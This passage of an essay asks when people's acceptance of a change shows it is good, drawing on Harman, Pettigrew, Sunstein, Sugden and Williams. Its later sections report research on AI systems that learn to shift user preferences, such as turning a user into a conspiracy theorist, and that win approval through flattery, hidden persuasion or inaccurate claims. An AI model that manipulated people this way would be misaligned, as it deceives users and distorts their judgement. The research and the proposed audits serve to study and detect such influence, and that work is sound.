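People accepted 130 of the 200 changes (65%) and refused the other 70, including half of the bad ones. All 130 accepted changes are still in force, but only 14 of the refused ones are. A historian who studied only these 144 surviving laws would find 90% acceptance and wrongly conclude that people accept almost any change.

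Repeal also affects how much we can infer from acceptance of a particular law. Before any repeals, acceptance is 1.6 times as likely for a good change as for a bad one (80% against 50%). Among surviving laws, it is only 1.14 times as likely (80 out of 84 against 50 out of 60), because many of the refused laws have been repealed. Survival is also evidence, since it is 1.4 times as likely for a good change (84% against 60%), and multiplying 1.4 by 1.14 gives 1.6 again. Someone who argues that a law must be good because it has lasted and people accept it can therefore claim a combined ratio of only 1.6. Multiplying 1.4 by the original 1.6 would count much of the same evidence twice.

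Looking only at laws that survived makes people seem more accepting of change than they are, but selection can also have the opposite effect. Pollsters are more likely to ask about changes people still argue over, such as Brexit and abortion, than about a new postal code or a standard plug size, so the available polls may make people seem less accepting than they are.

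## What follows if people would be content either way

Suppose a researcher compares A with a well-matched B and finds that people accept whichever one they get. Someone may still have to decide whether to keep A, or which of the two another town should adopt. Philosophers have studied the same problem in personal decisions, where people can often predict that they will be glad of whichever option they choose.

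Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one now, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child and be glad she waited. So reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" leads her to conclude both that she should conceive now and that she shouldn't. These conclusions can't both be true, so this reasoning fails at least sometimes. But the contradiction doesn't show which conclusion is wrong, or why the reasoning seems sound in other cases, as when Harman stays in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she expects to be glad the next day.

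Harman also rejects the common view that you can't go wrong in such a choice. On that view, the girl's predictions show that waiting and having the baby now would each be reasonable, and those two conclusions are compatible. But the girl's life will go much better if she waits, even though she would love the baby, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that.

She also can't settle the matter by asking which choice she would be *more* glad of. Harman describes a woman with four children, a career and a happy home, who barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she stops at four, she will be mildly glad of it. If she has a fifth, she will find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, even though she recognizes that stopping would have been wiser. Love stirs stronger feelings than prudence, so she would be more glad of the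 worse choice. Pollsters could make the same mistake about public spending. Residents may love a new park and be only mildly pleased with storm drains that have prevented a flood, but that isn't a reason to choose the park over the drains.

### How attachment changes what people want

Harman's explanation begins with a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which "I'll be glad I did it" seems to rely on. Under this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably believes that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable, and that she will be in no worse a position to judge by then.

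A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If you know that you will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when you will be at least as well informed, you can treat your future self as an expert and believe it today. Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer, unlike what is true, can change in the meantime, because it depends partly on whom we love. The mother at thirty can't wish her child away because she loves him in particular, but at fourteen she has no such child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason for preferring his existence. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a mother who understands this. She is glad she had her son, but she thinks she should not have had a child as a teenager and wouldn't recommend it to anyone.

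People also become attached to their own characters. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves, although she likes her present tendency to challenge authority. She expects the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value those traits. She doesn't think this is a good reason to join. If a country introduced national service, former conscripts might approve of it because they had come to value the traits it gave them, but people who had never served would be just as attached to their own.

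### Deafness, a disputed example

Parents of a deaf baby may be able to choose a cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve so that the child can perceive speech. If they decline it, deafness will shape the child's friendships, interests and personality, and the child will very likely become a happy deaf adult. The parents and child will then be glad of the decision. They will probably also be glad if the parents choose the implant.

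In her 2015 paper, Harman supposes a safe and complete cure for deafness, which sets aside objections to surgery and to the shortcomings of present implants. She thinks the parents should choose it, because deafness limits a person's possibilities and the distinctive experiences it offers don't outweigh the loss.

Some deaf adults argue that nobody should cure deafness in babies, even if it were possible. They are glad to be deaf, and they hear the wish for a cure as a judgement on their own lives. In the documentary *Sound and Fury*, a man tells his mother, "I didn't know you didn't accept deafness until now." Harman replies that people can value deaf adults as they are and still choose hearing for a baby whom deafness hasn't yet shaped. But Howard reports that many deaf people reject the word "cure" because they don't think deafness needs one and because implants don't make anyone fully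 hearing. Deaf advocates also judge an implant by whether the child gains access to any language, including sign language, not only by how well the child speaks.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticizes the view that a deaf person's contentment is an adaptive preference. Howard lists her among the philosophers who hold that some disabilities make a body different but not inherently worse. When deaf people do have fewer options, Howard says, the cause may be the way others treat them. Harman denies that parents who could change a child's race or sexual orientation ought to do so, and suggests that this may be because the burdens of those traits come almost wholly from prejudice. She doesn't think that most of the burdens of deafness come from prejudice.

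Harman and Barnes agree that a deaf person who is glad to be deaf isn't necessarily making a mistake. They disagree about whether being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Being glad isn't evidence either way, because attachment would make the person glad to be deaf whether or not it is worse.

Part of Harman's argument depends on the disputed claim that deafness is considerably worse. The teenage mother case is enough to refute Reflection for Desires. But Harman also believes that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in *every* way she should care about. The teenage mother case doesn't show this, because her choice was better for the child she actually has. The deafness case would show it, but only if the disputed claim is true.

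### When gladness is still evidence

Progress on her paper matters more than the film, which is why Harman should stay in to write and why she will be glad she did. Gladness is a good sign here because the merit of the choice causes it. Harman therefore treats it as defeasible evidence, which counts unless some further fact cancels it. Such facts include attachment to a person and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Gladness also stops counting if it is unreasonable or rests on misleading evidence.

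Howard is more sceptical. Suppose Harman could either write or spend the evening with an old friend. She would be glad of either, although neither would change whom she loves or who she is. Howard concludes that gladness about one option isn't even a defeasible reason by itself, and that we always have to consider the other option too. That goes slightly too far, because gladness about one option can be weak evidence, just as acceptance of A can be before anyone knows about B. Learning that the other option would please her just as much may cancel that evidence.

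To find out whether attachment is the cause, Harman suggests in a later paper that we ask people for their reasons. If a father says that parenthood improved his life because he can't imagine being without his daughter, we should discount his answer. If he considers what parenthood gave him, what he gave up for it and what his life would have been like otherwise, his answer may be informative. A council could ask residents about a 20 limit in the same way. "The evenings are quieter" is a better reason than "this is how we do things here".

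But people who have rationalized a change will also have reasons to offer, so the council should measure the noise as well.

### Glad of one choice, sorry about the other

Harman also considers a principle for cases where you would be content with only one of the options. If you would be glad you did something and would regret not doing it, you should do it, provided that both attitudes are reasonable and neither comes from being in a worse position to judge. She leaves open whether this is true. Howard reads her as rejecting it and defends a similar principle. For example, someone deciding whether to sing on karaoke night has enough reason to sing if she would be glad she did and sorry if she didn't.

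A counterexample to the principle would be someone who should do something even though she would reasonably regret doing it and would reasonably be glad if she hadn't. Attachment can explain the gladness. The regret would require what Harman calls a reasonable aversion, which makes it reasonable to wish you hadn't made a choice even if it was the best one. Harman considers torture as a possible source of such an aversion, but if a mother had to undergo torture to save her child, it doesn't seem that she could reasonably regret it. Harman finds no clear example, though she doesn't claim that there is none.

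Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a case that poses a different problem for the principle. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He values both lives highly and slightly prefers parenthood. If he doesn't adopt, his values will stay the same. If he does, he will come to value a parent's life much less than he does now, and a child-free life even less.

| When he is asked | Value of child-free life | Value of a parent's life |
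|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

A parent's life has the higher score in every row, so he will be glad if he adopts and sorry if he doesn't. The principle therefore recommends adopting. But that would give him a life he values at 12, when he could have had one he valued at 120. Pettigrew thinks it would be better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret. Open for Debate's post *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021) notes that the philosopher Krister Bykvist has also described a version of this case.

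A defender of the principle could reply that someone whose values collapse like this, perhaps through depression, is in a worse position to judge, so the principle wouldn't apply. Or the defender could deny that a 12 in one row can be compared with a 120 in another. If we can only compare scores within a row, nothing counts against adopting. But people do seem to make comparisons across rows, as when they say that moving abroad left them less satisfied with everything.

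If such comparisons make sense, even one-way acceptance can't prove that a policy is better. People might prefer A to B whichever was in force, yet be much less satisfied with their lives under A.

### Sunstein's answer and Sugden's objection

When people would be content either way, a government can first ask what they wanted before it acted. Ted, a character in Sunstein's paper, wished he could stop smoking, and graphic warnings on cigarette packets finally made him stop. If he would also have been content to keep smoking, the government could use his earlier wish to decide between the two outcomes.

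Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how common such people are. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had an issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question covered even small issues in any part of life, and that it nudged people by beginning with "Many people believe". He would rather count the people who use tools that restrain them. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That would be nearly 6% of users in a year if nobody used it twice.

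When people had no clear earlier preference, Sunstein rules out options they don't approve of afterwards. Gretchen eats high-calorie meals in her office cafeteria and likes them a lot. After her employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, she eats those and likes them a lot too. Her approval doesn't favour either layout, but if she had disliked the salads, the new layout would have failed this test. The test would rule out very little in a population that came to like nearly everything.

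Sunstein proposes choosing among the remaining options by either studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people typically select when they have to choose actively. For health plans like Mary's, researchers could compare the finances and health of similar people in each plan, or give people full information and no default and see which plan they choose. But informed people may have different needs from everyone else, just as drivers who opt out of a default may differ from those who keep it.

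Sugden doubts that there is always a settled preference to discover. In his view, preferences depend on context, and a nudge changes the context rather than replacing one preference with another. He argues that psychology doesn't support the idea of latent preferences, the stable ones that people would supposedly reveal if they were fully informed and free from error. Gretchen's case illustrates the problem, since Sunstein stipulates that she has no bias, yet she eats what is in front of her. If informed people do the same, their choices can't show which layout is better, though a study of their health might.

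Relying on welfare also has a drawback, because it may allow paternalism. Sunstein writes that he and Thaler openly accept a mild form of it. Sugden replies that if welfare is the final standard, the best judge of it might in principle be an official rather than the person concerned. He thinks governments should be bound by people's own judgements, but those judgements conflict when people would be content either way.

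*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein 2025) extends the problem to life-changing choices, after which people might be happy either way. Paul and Sunstein think welfare criteria may still decide between the options, despite serious questions about incommensurability. *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein 1994) calls goods incommensurable when people don't assess them along a single metric.

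Parenthood shows how hard this can be. The philosopher L. A. Paul has cited studies in which parents are often less happy than other people. Harman, herself a parent, replies that ordinary happiness is not the main thing that makes parenthood valuable. Better measurements of happiness wouldn't resolve that dispute. Sunstein (2019) acknowledges in *Back to Mill* that the real problem might be the philosophical question of what it means to have a good life. Direct inquiry is more promising for health plans, since almost everyone agrees that unpaid medical bills are bad.

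### Weighing earlier values against later ones

Pettigrew also describes a happier parent, who would be content either way. He now values a child-free life at 12 and a parent's life at 8, and those values will stay the same if he doesn't adopt. If he adopts, he will value a parent's life at 128 and a child-free one at 4. He would therefore approve afterwards if a government nudged him into adopting. Pettigrew at first finds this verdict wrong, because the nudge succeeds by changing what the man wants. The Open for Debate post points out that a government could even win his later approval after using subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

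An obvious remedy is to require his approval both before and after the nudge. This blocks the nudge in the happy parent's case, since he prefers a child-free life beforehand. But the unhappy parent, whose values collapse, would approve at both times of a nudge that made his life worse. Pettigrew therefore rejects the test in this form. He still asks at both times, but he wants each answer to take account of the person's values at other times too. Before the decision, the calculation is:

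value of an option = (present weight × present value) + (future weight × future value)

In his example, the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4.

| Case | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99 | 120 |

So the happy parent should adopt and the unhappy one should not. In the happy parent's case, Pettigrew ends up accepting the nudge that had seemed wrong. These results hardly depend on the exact weights. Adopting is the better choice for the happy parent if the future self's weight is above about 3%, and the worse choice for the unhappy parent if it is above about 7%.

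This method need not repeat the mistake of the mother who compares how glad she would be, if the numbers measure how much she values each life as a whole. Suppose that with four children she would value her life at 100 and a life with a fifth at 70. With five, she would value her life at 60 and a life without the youngest at 5. She would be more glad to have had the fifth child (by 55 points) than to have stopped at four (by 30), but she would value her life with five children less than she would have valued her life with four. With Pettigrew's weights, having the fifth child scores 67.5 and stopping scores 100. A survey that asked only how strongly people would object to losing what they have would miss this difference.

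A government would also have to know how much weight a person gives to each of their selves. Many people seem to give less weight to a future self they don't see themselves in. Pettigrew suggests learning the weights from what people say and from their past choices. If someone has never settled on any weights, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favour it.

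### Deciding for someone else

A baby has few settled values to weigh against the ones she will have later. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental authority as a wager that children will eventually see the wisdom of their parents' decisions. Howard accepts that a child's future attitudes can help justify a decision, but limits this reasoning in several ways.

Parents must ask whether the child's attitudes under each option would be reasonable. They shouldn't choose the option the child would be most glad about, because their decision will shape the values by which the child judges it. Even if this reasoning succeeds, it shows only that the decision is a permissible way to treat that child. The parents may still have obligations to other people, or a better option.

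This explains why it was wrong to break the future clown's legs. The father knows that the injury will leave his son with fewer options, so he can't tell whether his son's later gratitude would be more than adaptation. If he leaves the legs alone, his son will be glad, and reasonably so. Only this second prediction is reliable, and it supports leaving the legs alone.

Howard thinks the mother of a deaf baby is in a different position, because she can reasonably deny that deafness would significantly reduce her child's options. The child would then be glad either way, and reasonably so, so the mother has to decide on other grounds. Howard says this doesn't make the two choices equally good.

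Much therefore depends on what counts as reducing someone's options. Harman would say deafness does. If every reduction made later gladness suspect, parents who sent a child to a demanding ballet school could never treat her gratitude as evidence that they chose well, even if she had come to love ballet for good reasons.

### Are the two options on a par?

One might still think that if people would be content with either option, the options must be on a par. Philosophers call two options on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. If two jobs were exactly equal, raising one salary by $10 a year would make that job the better one. The raise wouldn't do this if the jobs were on a par, as a career in medicine and one in music might be.

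We can test this reading with two options when one is obviously better. Two phone contracts might be identical except that one has an extra charge of $1 a month that buys nothing. Many customers would be content with whichever they had. By this reading the two contracts would be on a par, but the one with the extra charge is plainly worse.

Answers to Samuelson and Zeckhauser's job question suggest the same thing, although the groups were small. Students were equally willing to stay in a job on either coast, but clearly preferred one coast when both jobs were new.

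Contentment either way is some evidence that two options are about equally good, but in the earlier calculation with three hypotheses it raised the probability of that only from 33% to 39%. Better evidence would come from people who know both options well and have no attachment to either. If they couldn't rank the options, and still couldn't after a small improvement to one of them, parity would be a good explanation.

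It matters whether two options are on a par or one is better and we don't know which. If they are on a par, tossing a coin is reasonable. But a fourteen-year-old who tossed one because she would be glad either way would have an even chance of making the worse choice.

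## When whoever makes the change can also produce the acceptance

A promoter is anyone who makes a change and can also influence how people judge it. For example, a council that lowers a speed limit also prints the leaflets explaining it, and a government that reforms the law also decides what schools teach about it. The more influence a promoter has, the less an observer usually learns from people's acceptance of the change.

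### What a campaign does to the evidence

Suppose residents, left to themselves, would accept a good change with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4. The council then runs a campaign that has the same chance of turning a refusal into acceptance whether the change is good or bad.

| Chance of turning a refusal into acceptance | Acceptance if the change is good | Acceptance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is good, starting from 50% |
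|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Unlike acceptance, refusal is equally strong evidence against a change whether or not someone has promoted it heavily. With the 90% campaign, residents refuse a good change with probability 0.02 and a bad one with probability 0.06. They are three times as likely to refuse the bad one, the same ratio as without a campaign.

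Promoters also choose which changes to spend money on. Suppose the council expects residents to accept good changes without a campaign, so it runs its 90% campaign only for bad ones. Residents then accept good changes with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.94. The ratio is 0.85, so their acceptance is slight evidence *against* the change.

An honest campaign can instead strengthen the evidence. If it turned half the refusals into acceptance when the change was good and none when it was bad, the ratio would rise from 2 to 2.25. But a campaign has to favour good changes very strongly to avoid weakening the evidence, because good changes are refused less often to begin with. In this example, it would have to be six times as likely to overturn a refusal of a good change as a refusal of a bad one to keep the ratio at 2.

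### Passing the symmetry test by promoting one side

A promoter can also make acceptance look one-way when it isn't. Suppose that without any campaign, 50% of residents would accept a 20 limit and 40% would accept a 40 limit. The council adopts the 20 limit, and its leaflets raise acceptance of it to 75%. Photographs of crashed cars in the leaflets also put people off higher limits, so only 25% would now accept a 40 limit.

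| What the council promotes | Accept 20 if it takes effect | Accept 40 if it takes effect | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 limit, whichever limit takes effect | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| Whichever limit takes effect | 75% | 70% | 5 |
| Neither limit | 50% | 40% | 10 |

The first two rows are different answers to what would have happened if the 40 limit had taken effect. In the first, we change the limit but keep the leaflets the same. In the second, we imagine a council that wanted a 40 limit and printed leaflets with photographs of ambulances arriving in time. A defender who uses the first version will report a gap of 50 points, nearly all of which comes from the leaflets. The second version is fairer, and also more realistic, because a council is unlikely to bring in a 40 limit while campaigning against it.

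However, equal promotion has reduced a real difference of ten points to five, and campaigns that each won over nine in ten opponents would reduce it to one (95% against 94%). Two-way acceptance after two powerful campaigns therefore shows mainly that the campaigns were powerful. If researchers can find residents whom no campaign has reached, their answers will preserve more of the difference.

Equal promotion is also hard to define. If the same budget persuades more people to accept the 20 limit because the accident figures support it, that advantage comes from the merits and should stay in the comparison. An advantage gained because the council hired a better designer for one set of leaflets should be excluded. The experiment with Donald Trump's conflicting statements avoided part of this problem, because the same politician endorsed both sides.

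### Williams's critical theory principle

Bernard Williams dealt with a similar problem in his account of when a state is legitimate. As Aytac explains, Williams thought that a state owes each of its subjects an acceptable justification for its power. A tyrant can keep order through terror, but then his rule is no better than the violence that politics should replace. The justification must make sense in terms of the society's own values.

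A state that controls schools and newspapers can teach people to find its justification acceptable. Williams therefore added the critical theory principle, under which acceptance does not count if the state's coercive power produced it. In an earlier version, he argued that if someone learns she accepts a moral claim *solely* because of another person's power, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

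Aytac reads the principle as an epistemic criterion, a test of how people form their beliefs and not of how the state treats them. A belief fails the test if it rests on circular reasoning. People accept that their rulers are legitimate because their instructors say so, but they have no independent way to check whether the instructors are reliable. Some philosophers consider this kind of circularity harmless unless there is reason to distrust the source. In this case there is a reason, because rulers have an interest in keeping their position.

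Williams wanted his principle to identify subtle coercion, but Aytac argues that it sometimes finds coercion where there is none. Suppose a ruler discriminates against outsiders. This strengthens the other citizens' sense of belonging with the ruler, and they accept the justification of the ruler's power only because of that shared identity. The principle excludes their acceptance because the ruler's power produced it, even though the ruler coerces only the outsiders. Aytac compares these citizens to someone who becomes careless about her safety after the police arrest an attacker. The arrest affects her beliefs, but the police haven't coerced her.

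One might object that the ruler has left the insiders unable to judge without bias. Aytac replies that domination requires an imbalance, and the ruler may be just as biased as they are. He proposes excluding acceptance only when the power in question is the sole cause of that acceptance and someone exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it.

The revision may improve a theory of domination, but it wouldn't help an observer judge whether the ruler's policies are good. The insiders would probably have accepted the opposite policies from a ruler they felt the same bond with. Their acceptance would then be two-way, even without coercion.

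Williams's principle and the symmetry test also give different results when a state teaches something true. Suppose a state requires vaccination against measles, and its compulsory schools teach that the vaccine works. It works so well that young adults have never seen a case of measles and accept the requirement only because of what they learned at school. Williams's principle, read strictly, excludes their acceptance. Now suppose the state had instead banned the vaccine and taught that it was useless. Children would have caught measles, and parents would have noticed that children in neighbouring countries did not. If the ban would have lost public support for this reason, acceptance is one-way and is some evidence for the requirement, even though the people who accept it have never examined the evidence themselves.

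That result depends on people being able to discover the truth. If schools teach that the country's founder won a battle a thousand years ago, pupils would probably have believed just as readily that he lost it, had they been taught that instead.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose that in one valley the eldest child inherits the whole farm, while in the next the children divide it. No ruler imposed either custom or taught people to like it, and the families in each valley would have been just as content with the other valley's custom. Williams's principle gives no reason to exclude their acceptance, because no coercive power produced it. But their acceptance can't show which custom is better, because they would have accepted either one.

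### AI systems that can change what people want

If developers train an AI system to satisfy preferences that it can also change, it can become a promoter without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who can be in either of two states of mind. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing them. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural one.

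When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he is still in his natural state and rates this at −100. He is then in the influenced state and rates each further one at 100. If the system's goal is to maximize the total of his ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead after three, so its best strategy over three or more steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If only his final opinion counts, influencing him is the best strategy even when there is just one step.

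Bob would therefore endorse whichever policy the system adopted. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone can't show which of his states of mind to trust, because the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. For instance, the system might persuade Bob, who has a bad back, to do exercises that he dislikes at first but later wants to continue.

Under the last of these goals, only the final opinion counts. A common way of training chatbots is similar, because people rate the answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues warn that this training may reward a chatbot for winning approval by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out information.

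They compared eight possible goals and found problems with all of them. A system that always uses Bob's initial preferences will keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one. If it instead uses the preferences he would have developed without it, it can't help him improve on them. The most cautious goal allows only behaviour that Bob, in every state of mind he could reach, would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and in his case only doing nothing meets that standard.

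Even the cautious goal can allow a bad outcome. If a system arranged the adoption for Pettigrew's unhappy parent, he would approve before and after, although he would end up with a life he valued much less. Comparing a change with doing nothing also differs from the symmetry test, which compares it with the opposite change. The opposite of making Bob a conspiracy theorist would be working equally hard to make him distrust conspiracy theories, and he might be content with that too.

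### How far AI can move opinion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy proposals. On a 100-point scale, the models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

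However, the persuaders argued for only one side of each proposal. The results show that AI can produce a good deal of agreement with A, but they don't show whether it could have produced as much with B.

The accuracy of the arguments seems to have mattered little. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study that Hackenburg also led, 81% of the AI models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

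*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested both directions by having models argue for or against conspiracy theories. On average, arguing against a theory changed people's beliefs no more than arguing for it, although it more often produced very large changes. But in conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory had about three times as much effect on what people were willing to post on social media. Someone who counted posts would therefore see a much larger difference between the two directions than someone who asked people what they believed.

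One model refused most requests to argue for conspiracy theories. A promoter who can campaign only through such a model will mostly campaign for true claims, so people's agreement may be better evidence than it would be without a campaign, as with the honest council.

True claims may have a bigger advantage over false ones when people are already confident. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued for true or false answers to people who disagreed. When people were only 50% confident in their answer, the models were about one percentage point more successful with true answers than with false ones. At 90% confidence, the advantage was about 17 points, because people who were confidently right were hard to mislead. Few people are confident about how a new policy will turn out, so a promoter may find it almost as easy to win early acceptance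 for a bad policy as for a good one. People who had lived with similar policies would be harder to mislead.

These results are all far below the sixfold advantage that the council's campaign needed to keep the evidence at full strength. But they measure different things, and the sixfold figure depends on the invented probabilities.

### The same instructions, reversed

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to promoting two opposite positions equally. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot, and the issue was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. One group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Another group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view whenever the subject came up naturally.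 So supporters of a basic income heard arguments against it, and opponents heard arguments for it.

| Type of persuasion | Supporters' shift against basic income | Opponents' shift towards it |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.022 | 0.057 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Open persuasion moved supporters almost twice as far as opponents, but hidden persuasion moved opponents further. The hidden effects are so small that this reversal may be due to chance, but the researchers found a likely reason for it. Over the eight weeks, people whose chatbot favoured a basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, while people whose chatbot opposed it averaged 1.8.

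The two sets of hidden instructions were identical except for the words that stated the chatbot's position. With the first draft of the instructions, the chatbot raised the subject in 8 of 40 test conversations when it favoured a basic income and in 2 of 40 when it opposed one. The researchers then revised the instructions to make these rates more equal, but a gap remained. Arguments for a basic income were easier to fit into a conversation, and arguments against it often began by acknowledging its supposed benefits. Anyone who wants to promote A and B equally therefore has to check what people heard as well as what the promoter tried to say.

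The experiment also can't show that the same people would change their views in either direction. Supporters and opponents are different people, and only the 99 neutral participants in the hidden-persuasion group had their chatbot's position chosen at random.

The choice of model can make promotion unequal too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If supporters of A had used Claude and supporters of B had used Grok, some of the difference in acceptance might come from the models.

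AI may also be better at weakening opposition than at creating enthusiasm. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI that was told either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. Weakening people's views may be enough for a promoter who only needs them to stop resisting. A survey that counted the absence of opposition as acceptance would then show that people accepted the change, although few had come to think it was right.

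### A changed opinion is not yet an accepted change

All these experiments measured opinions or statements on particular questions. Nobody received a basic income or lived under one of the British proposals, so the results don't show how well an AI could get people to accept a social change. The effect of talking to an AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later.

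Reaching people is also difficult outside an experiment. Velez and colleagues treated their question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by one. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even though the researchers added features to encourage such conversations. People in this group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence yet of AI persuasion working in the real world, despite the strong results in studies.

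A promoter who can also make the change has advantages that these experiments left out. Once a law is in force, status quo bias and rationalization raise support for it even without a chatbot, and the promoter can repeat its message for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies that build AI models could also influence public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

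Outsiders could look for this kind of influence. Velez and colleagues suggest auditing chatbots to detect when their answers to the same prompts change and become more political. Auditors could also ask a chatbot to argue for a new law and then for its opposite. If it argued well for the law but refused to argue for the opposite, they would know that people who relied on it had not heard both sides equally. A refusal can be justified, as with the model that refused to promote conspiracy theories, so auditors would still have to judge whether the opposite deserved a good argument.
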